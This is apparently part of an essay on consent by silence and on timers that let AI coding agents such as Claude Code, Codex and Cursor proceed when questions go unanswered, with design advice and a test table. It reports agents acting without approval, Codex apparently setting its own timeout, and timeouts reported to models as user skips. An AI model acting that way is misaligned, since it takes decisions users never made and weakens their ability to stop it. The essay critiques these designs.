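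Under a diplomatic silence procedure, an international body can circulate a draft and adopt it if no member objects by a deadline. The United Nations General Assembly adopted such a procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic prevented normal meetings, and gave members at least 72 hours to object. A government can stay silent about a text it dislikes because objecting openly would lose it goodwill. Here too, silence can authorise a decision without reliably predicting whether the member agrees with it.

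These systems share five conditions that the travel agent's original timer mostly lacked:

| Condition | How the institutions meet it | The travel agent's timer |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient has accepted the rule, or holds a position that comes with it | Congress gave the agencies their deadlines, and members of the United Nations adopted theirs | The designer chose it alone |
| The sender can prove notice | The merger clock starts with a complete filing | Shah had left before the question arrived |
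| The recipient knows the deadline and has time to use it | 30 days for the agencies, at least 72 hours for diplomats | 64 hours, none of them working hours |
| Objecting is cheap | A reply or a short letter is often enough | One tap, but only if she opens the question |
| Responding is part of the recipient's job | Agencies and diplomatic missions have staff who watch for deadlines | She was off duty until the deadline |

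Together, the conditions make it fair to hold people responsible for not objecting. Requiring prior acceptance prevents someone from creating a duty to reply just by sending a letter, as the uncle in *Felthouse* tried to do. Notice and time give the recipient a real choice. If objecting is easy, people don't stay silent just to avoid the trouble of saying no, and a duty to respond makes it reasonable to expect anyone with an objection to raise it.

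Apache meets the last condition only loosely, because a volunteer may be on holiday for two weeks. It compensates by treating silence as consent for changes it can undo and requiring votes for releases. A designer who can't guarantee that users will be at work could do the same.

### Giving an agent's timer the same conditions

Suppose Shah's company wants the travel agent to book certain trips when she doesn't reply. She has agreed to the rule and to deal with travel questions during working hours. The timer could then work like this:

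1. The agent sends the question and states what it will do, the most it will spend and when.
2. The timer starts when Shah opens the question. If she never opens it, the agent keeps waiting or drops the booking.
3. The clock counts only her working hours. If she opens the question at 16:00 on Friday and has eight working hours to respond, the deadline is 16:00 on Monday, assuming that she works from 09:00 to 17:00. An out-of-office notice pauses it.
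4. Any objection stops the timer, whichever channel she uses. If the channel for objections is down, the timer stops too.
5. At the deadline, the software rechecks the fare and the calendar. It acts only if the facts still fit what it told her, and its permission to act soon expires.

In the original story, step 2 alone would have prevented the purchase, because Shah had not opened the question. The drawback, which is hard to avoid, is that many timers will never start, so they are of limited use for reaching people who ignore their messages. If the company wants a decision from somebody who never looks, it needs another approver or a rule that she has agreed to in advance, because a longer countdown would not help.

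One person's silence can't count as another's consent, as with the colleague's results on the idle computer. Each person whose rights are at stake would need to have accepted the rule and received the notice, unless somebody else has the authority to decide for them.

### Whether a setting can give consent in advance

The agreement the timer relies on will often be a choice in a settings menu. Suppose Shah once switched on the option "If I don't answer within eight working hours, go ahead." Timers such as Claude Code's raise the question of whether a choice like this counts as consent to each default action that follows.

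There is a strong argument that silence can count as consent. People often settle many future cases with one decision, as when they tell a bank to pay the rent every month. Shah could tell the agent to book any fare under £450 for a client without asking her. If she can do that, it seems odd to deny her a more cautious instruction, under which the agent tells her first and books only if she doesn't object. The chance to object gives her more control than she would have under the first instruction. Ignoring the setting would also override her explicit choice.

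American law on clubs follows the same structure, with customers expressly consenting to the plan and silence counting as consent to each item. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) reports that Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's director of consumer protection, said negative-option subscriptions can lower transaction costs and give people "uninterrupted service". Similarly, an agent that stops for every unanswered question inconveniences someone who was happy for it to continue.

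The comparison with a standing instruction is imperfect because "Any fare under £450 for this client" describes a group of purchases, while "Go ahead" specifies only a waiting time. When Shah switched the option on, she may have been thinking of flight times, and she couldn't have known that the agent would later ask to delete a folder. The agent's questions would determine what she had agreed to.

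A well-designed agent handles routine steps by itself and asks about those that are unusual, costly or outside its authority. A setting that lets it go ahead whenever a question goes unanswered therefore applies mainly to actions that somebody thought needed a person's approval. The setting becomes more dangerous as the agent gets better at picking out such actions.

It also matters who turned the setting on. If the maker turns it on by default, a user who leaves it alone has done no more than the visitor who left Planet49's pre-ticked box alone. The maker would be using silence to establish the rule that silence counts as consent. If an administrator turned it on for all staff, the company may have agreed to risk its own money, but Shah has not agreed to risk anything of hers.

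A user who switches on a timer consents in advance only to the kinds of action that the setting described at the time, a limited answer that is consistent with both sides of the argument. A designer can test the wording by asking whether it would be clear enough to follow as a standing instruction without the timer. "Book changeable tickets up to £150 for meetings in my calendar" passes, so "book them unless I object within eight working hours" is acceptable too. "Do whatever you asked me about" is far too vague, and adding a countdown doesn't make it more specific.

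| Action after no reply | Could a setting cover it? |
|---|---|
| Choose the 08:10 flight over the 10:30 on an approved trip, with a changeable ticket | Yes, if it covers choices between travel options |
| Place a free hold on a seat | Yes, if it covers holds and limits their number |
| Buy a ticket that Shah can still cancel for a full refund when she returns | Yes, if it covers purchases and states a maximum price |
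| Buy a non-refundable ticket for £515 | Only if it names non-refundable purchases and a ceiling at least that high, and asking first is safer |
| Accept a new standing instruction that the agent has proposed | No, because silence would then widen the agent's own authority |
| Delete a colleague's files | No, because the colleague's consent isn't hers to give |
| Agree to a hotel's marketing emails where European law requires consent | No, because her silence would reach the hotel disguised as a click |
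| Make a payment for which her bank requires a password and her phone | No, because a timer can't provide either proof |

The designer should leave such a setting off until the user chooses it, offer a separate choice for each kind of action, and show an example of what the agent would do. Like any standing instruction, the choice can go stale, particularly if the timer has rarely run out and Shah has forgotten about it. The agent should therefore tell her each time it acts because the timer ran out, and explain how to switch the timer off. The setting should also end on a fixed date unless she renews it. If it renewed automatically, the agent could go on acting under a rule she no longer wanted, just as subscribers go on paying for services until their card is replaced and they have to decide whether to continue.

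## Building a timed default: lessons from coding agents

In early July 2026, Claude Code stopped waiting for some users to answer its questions. Timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes a developer whose agent asked which of several approaches he wanted, then picked one and started work while he was still thinking. This happened twice more before he found the cause, a timer he had never switched on that made the agent carry on if he didn't answer within 60 seconds.

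The timer reportedly arrived in version 2.1.198. Anthropic's release notes, *v2.1.198*, came out on 1 July and list about 30 changes, but not the timer. They do include another change that reduced questions, which was that some background agents would now open a draft pull request when they finished "instead of stopping to ask".

Anthropic soon reversed the default. From version 2.1.200, questions wait for an answer unless the user turns the timer on. Tsukuboshi (2026) described the new setting in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* on 5 July, four days before the developer complained, so the developer was probably still running an older version. He advised readers to set the timer to "never", but the setting exists only from version 2.1.200, where "never" is already the default. Updating alone should have fixed his problem, which shows that a bad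 default can still affect people who haven't updated after its maker has withdrawn it.

Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, explained it on Hacker News. Users had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and internal feedback on the timer had been good. He apologised and wrote that the timer should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog. One developer who replied had run into the problem the timer was meant to solve, having left Claude Code to work for hours and come back to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question.

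Thariq also wrote that he had not built the question tool as a "safety gate", though some users treated it as one. The tool handles clarifying questions, and the setting applies only to those, not to the separate prompts Claude Code uses to ask for permission. But a clarifying question can contain a request for approval. If an agent asks "Should I test this on the live database or a copy?", the answer "live" permits something dangerous. A designer therefore has to decide which questions may time out based on what the answers would allow, not on which tool the agent used.

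### Timers in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex had a 60-second timer as well. In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, Mercer (2026) traces it to an optional field, autoResolutionMs, in the agent's request for input. If the field is present, the program that displays the question may resolve it after the stated interval. Mercer suggests giving Codex a standing instruction to omit the field, or installing a script that removes it before the question reaches the screen. The script is more dependable because a model may not follow an instruction.

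If an instruction to Codex can remove the timer, Codex itself must be adding it. That is a poor arrangement, because an agent built to finish tasks shouldn't control how long people have to stop it.

The timer also ran in Plan mode, where the agent plans before changing anything. A short timer does more harm here than almost anywhere else, because a user who has just asked for a plan is probably still at the screen, and their answers affect all the work that follows. A developer who replied to Thariq said that OpenAI had refused to let users turn the timer off, and that some had added the option themselves by modifying Codex's open-source code.

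Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported questions that had timed out to the model as skipped by the user. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a staff member confirmed that users could neither extend the timer nor turn it off. The model couldn't distinguish a user who had declined to answer from one who was still typing. A user who skips a question leaves the choice to the agent, but one who runs out of time has expressed no view. Reporting a timeout as a refusal would be just as untrue, and the agent might then drop an option that the user wanted.

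According to a June 2026 bug report, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, late answers never reached the agent, and the chat hung. Cursor has reportedly removed the automatic skip since then.

| Product | Who set the timer | What happened at the deadline | How a user could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early July 2026 | Anthropic | The agent continued without an answer | Update to version 2.1.200 |
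| Claude Code, from version 2.1.200 | The user | The agent continues with the options already selected | Leave the timer off |
| Codex in Plan mode, July 2026 | The agent, through an optional field | The program could resolve the question | Add an instruction or a script |
| Cursor, before the reported removal | Cursor | The agent received a skip | No setting available |

A timer isn't really opt-in if someone else can switch it on. Claude Code reads its timer setting only from the user's own settings file, so a downloaded project can't start a timer. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) also restricted programs that run Claude Code and pass it the user's answers. Claude Code now rejects any of these answers that sets an undocumented field called afkTimeoutMs, a name that suggests a timer for users who are "away from keyboard".

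### Which option the agent takes

Accounts of the Claude Code timer differ on what the agent does when it stops waiting. According to Anthropic's settings page as of July 2026, it continues with "whatever options you'd already selected". Tsukuboshi writes that it adopts the option pre-selected in the dialog. The developer at Timonweb reported that the agent picked an answer although he "never chose anything", but he was probably using the earlier version.

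These rules can lead to different results. In many menus, the first option is highlighted before the user touches a key. If a highlight counts as a selection, the order in which the agent lists the options determines the outcome. If only a deliberate selection counts, a user who is away has selected nothing, and Anthropic's wording doesn't cover that case.

The designer can avoid the ambiguity by fixing the default before the countdown starts and stating it in the question. Suppose a coding agent is building a small web application. At 14:00, it needs to know whether to store the data in SQLite, which keeps a database in a single file, or in PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server. The question could look like this:

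> **Where should the app keep its data?**
>
> - SQLite: one file, nothing to install
> - PostgreSQL: a separate server, better for many users at once
>
> With no reply by 14:10, the agent will use SQLite. You can change this later.
>
> [SQLite] [PostgreSQL] [Wait for me]
>
> 9 minutes 58 seconds left

The developer can now see what her silence will lead to. An agent that says only that it will use its best judgment doesn't tell her enough to decide whether to object. The countdown has to be visible from the first second, because a warning that appears near the end won't help someone who has looked away.

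### Telling an absent user from one who is thinking

After 60 seconds of silence, the software can't tell whether the user has gone to lunch or is comparing the options. A longer timer makes this mistake less often and costs surprisingly little. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions. For 300 of them the user is away for two hours, and for the other 700 the user is at the screen. Of the 700 replies, suppose 140 take more than one minute, 14 take more than five, and one takes more than ten. These are the results for the three lengths that Claude Code offers:

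| Timer | Agent time saved while users are away | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 595 hours | 140 |
| 5 minutes | 575 hours | 14 |
| 10 minutes | 550 hours | 1 |

Shortening the timer from ten minutes to one saves another 45 hours but cuts off 139 more replies, or one reply for every 19 minutes saved. These figures are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever people take minutes to think about an answer and are away for hours at a time. A designer can check whether this is true of their users by logging reply times with the timer off.

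Asking users whether they are leaving is even better. Another developer who replied to Thariq got good results by telling the agent that he was going to make dinner and that it should work for the next two hours. A product could offer this as a button: "I'm away until 19:00. Use the stated defaults for design choices." Because the user has said they are away, the agent doesn't have to wait even one minute for an answer, and the permission ends when the user returns.

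Some stalled jobs need only a notification, because the user may be in the next room and able to answer. Version 2.1.198, which reportedly introduced the timer, also added an alert for background sessions that need input. Anthropic's developer kit lets an application notify the user through Slack, email or a phone when Claude is waiting for approval.

If the product uses a countdown, any sign that the user is present should stop it. Claude Code's setting measures idle time, which suggests that a keypress restarts the clock. But a developer who scrolls through the options and then reads the code for ten minutes would still lose the chance to decide. It is safer to stop the countdown completely and offer a button marked "Carry on without me".

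The software also has to distinguish signs that the user is present from an answer. Several developers in the Hacker News discussion complained that Claude Code treated a click to bring the terminal to the front as a choice or an approval. The first click in an inactive window can reasonably stop a countdown, but it shouldn't select anything.

A user who returns in time may still be unable to stop the timer. Aident's *Claude Code AskUserQuestion Frozen?* describes a question that appeared while the user was in another window and no longer accepted input when they returned about 92 seconds later. In another run, the question still worked after 72 seconds, but two runs are too few to establish a threshold. If a frozen question also had a five-minute timer, the user would be unable to answer before the agent made the decision. The button that stops the countdown should therefore work even if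 the rest of the question freezes.

### Half-finished answers

A request from Claude Code can contain up to four questions with two to four options each, and some questions let the user choose several options. Suppose a developer is asked which features to build: email alerts, invoices or refunds. She ticks "email alerts" and goes to ask a colleague about the other two. If the timer submits what she has selected so far, the agent will conclude that she wants only email alerts. That is worse than no answer, because the agent will rely on a choice she never made.

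The software should save unfinished answers as a draft and send nothing until the user confirms them. This is needed even if the countdown stops when she ticks the first box, because she might close the window or lose her connection. The draft should still be there when she returns.

### Telling the agent that nobody answered

When the time runs out on the storage question, the agent should receive a message such as this:

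> No answer by 14:10. The user has not chosen an option. Use the stated default, SQLite, and record it as an assumption.

Developers who use Anthropic's kit can send this message using an existing type of reply. Their program can refuse the agent's request and attach an explanation, which Claude reads and may use to change its approach. The explanation needs to say that the program refused because nobody had answered, so that the agent doesn't conclude that the user objected.

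Requests for permission don't need a countdown. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for permission and lets the agent continue working. This also keeps long jobs from stalling, without treating silence as approval. The software should tell the agent that the refusal was automatic, because the user may be willing to approve the action when they return.

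The log should record the question and options as the user saw them, the default, the length of the timer, who set it, when it ran out, and whether anyone opened the question. It should also point to a copy of the work saved just before the agent applied the default. Without that copy, the promise that the user can change the choice later may be hard to keep.

### The list of assumptions

Claude Code can display a one-line recap when a user returns after a few minutes. That isn't enough for someone who has missed several questions. If the developer comes back at 17:00, she needs something more like this:

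> **Two questions timed out while you were away**
>
> 1. Data storage: the agent used SQLite from 14:10. Six files depend on this. Changing it would take about 50 minutes.
> 2. Date format: the agent used 31/12/2026 from 15:25. One file depends on this. Changing it would take about 2 minutes.
>
> For each: [Keep] [Change] [Show the code]

The most consequential assumption comes first, in case she reads only one. A single button marked "Keep all" would save her a click, but she could accept the storage decision without noticing it.

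The list also needs a limit, because assumptions accumulate. If the user would agree with each default 80% of the time, and the choices are independent, the chance that she agrees with all of them is 0.8ⁿ after *n* questions, or 51% after three and 33% after five. The risk can be higher when the choices aren't independent, since a question at 16:00 may come up only because of the wrong choice at 14:10. A designer could let the agent use three defaults in a row, then make it wait or limit it to work that doesn't depend on any of them.

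### When the answer comes late

The developer returns at 17:00 and answers "PostgreSQL". Since 14:10, the agent has spent 120 minutes on the app's screens, which work with either database, and 50 minutes on storage code that works only with SQLite.

Her answer is explicit, but she may have given it without knowing that a working version existed. When a question times out, the software should therefore replace it with a new one, such as "The app now uses SQLite. Switch to PostgreSQL? This would take about 50 minutes." She can then decide on the basis of the current facts. If her answer is already on its way when the screen changes, the agent should finish or reverse the step it is on, start nothing else that depends on SQLite, and show her the choices:

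| Response | What the agent does | Agent time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo everything | Restores the copy from 14:10 and starts again | 170 minutes | Throws away screens that were fine |
| Undo the storage code | Removes only what depends on SQLite and rebuilds it | 50 minutes | Needs a record of what depends on the choice |
| Repair | Converts the existing storage code to PostgreSQL | 25 minutes, plus any later fixes | May leave parts that still expect SQLite |
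| Keep | Leaves the app as it is | None | She doesn't get the database she chose |

A repair looks quickest, but it can leave faults behind. If there is a 20% chance that the agent misses something that later takes two hours to fix, the expected cost of the repair is

25 + 0.2 × 120 = 49 minutes

That is about as long as rebuilding the storage code would take, and rebuilding gives a cleaner result. If good tests reduce the chance of a missed fault to 5%, the repair takes 31 minutes on average and becomes the better choice.

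Undoing work can also destroy what people have added since. Suppose a colleague started trying out the app at 16:00 and has entered 40 customers. Restoring the copy from 14:10 would delete them, along with any code changes the colleague made. The agent would have to copy the customers into the new database first, or repair the app without restoring the old copy. It should check for changes by other people before it offers to undo anything.

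The developer has now made a choice, so the agent shouldn't decide on its own to keep SQLite, even if it expects her to be satisfied with it. It can point out that SQLite would probably be adequate for an app with ten users and let her change her mind. When a correction is trivial, as with the date format, the agent can make it and tell her.

### Asking without stopping

Much of this rework comes from making the agent stop at the question and then guess. *Asynchronous questions* stay open while the agent keeps working. OpenAI was reportedly testing them in an alpha version of Codex in September 2026.

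In the example, the agent could ask about storage at 14:00 and start on the screens immediately. It wouldn't need the answer until it finished them at 16:00. If the developer replied before then, the agent would have nothing to redo. If she replied at 16:20 and rejected its choice, it would have spent only 20 minutes on the wrong storage code. Under the ten-minute timer, it might have started that code at 14:10, before the screens.

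The deadline then depends on the work rather than a fixed number of minutes. The question should state the default and when the agent will need the answer: "The agent will start on storage at about 16:00 and will use SQLite if you haven't replied." If the estimate changes as the work proceeds, the displayed time has to change too. If the agent finishes the screens early, it should still wait until 16:00 unless it has given the user reasonable notice of the earlier time.

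An asynchronous question is harder to build because the agent has to know which parts of the task depend on the answer. If it misses a dependency, it can commit the user to an option while the question still appears open. For example, the screens might include a settings page that mentions a database file. A careful agent would keep such work separate until the answer arrived. Users are also more likely to miss a background question than one that stops the work, so they need a list of open questions as well as a list of assumptions.

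### When the answer and the deadline coincide

A user may press "PostgreSQL" just as the timer runs out. If one part of the software accepts the answer while another applies the default, the screen can show PostgreSQL while the agent builds with SQLite.

The conditional write that protected the team's budget also prevents this. The software can record an answer, and the timer a timeout, only while the question's state is still "open", so only one of them can succeed.

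If the timer expires before the developer answers, the software treats the answer as late and offers the developer the option to switch from the default to that answer. The screen should confirm a choice only after the database has accepted it and the agent has received it.

### A test script for timers

The tester needs a question with a ten-minute timer and a harmless default, and a clock that can be moved forward to avoid long waits. Each test should run everywhere users can be asked a question, such as the terminal, the code editor and any application built on the agent. The tester should also read the agent's record of what it received, because a question may look answered on the screen when the answer never reached the agent.

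A timer needs separate tests for computer sleep and session restarts. The release that made Claude Code's timer opt-in also fixed two faults in background sessions. Some sessions stopped partway through a task after the computer had slept. Others, after stalling and restarting, repeated work that the user had cancelled. A similar fault in a timer could restart a countdown that the user had stopped.

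| What the tester does | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Installs the product, triggers a question without changing any settings, and leaves for an hour | The question is still open, and the agent has assumed nothing |
| Lets a downloaded project, and then the agent, try to turn the timer on | The timer stays off both times |
| Turns the timer on and triggers a question | The default and the full countdown appear with the question |
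| Triggers a permission request and a question whose answer would allow a deletion, then leaves for an hour | The agent has received no approval and deleted nothing |
| Scrolls through the question after nine minutes, then does nothing for an hour | The countdown has stopped, and the question is still open |
| Switches to another window, then clicks on an option to return | The countdown stops, but the software selects nothing |
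| Returns after 30, 72 and 92 seconds, and again after nine minutes | The question accepts input each time, and "Wait for me" works |
| Ticks one of three boxes, closes the window and returns after an hour | The tick is saved as a draft, and the agent hasn't received it |
| Leaves the question untouched for ten minutes | The agent receives "no answer" and the stated default, and the log records a timeout |
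| Puts the computer to sleep with eight minutes left and wakes it two hours later | The default doesn't take effect on waking, and the user has time to respond |
| Presses "Wait for me", then restarts the program | The question is still open, with no countdown |
| Sends an answer within a few milliseconds of the deadline, 1,000 times | Each question has one outcome, and the screen, the log and the agent agree on it |
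| Chooses the other option an hour after the timeout | The agent receives the answer, shows what it has built and offers to change it |
| Edits a file after the timeout, then asks the agent to undo its work | The agent points out the edit and doesn't delete it without permission |
| Lets four questions time out when the limit is three | The agent waits at the fourth and lists the three assumptions when the tester returns |
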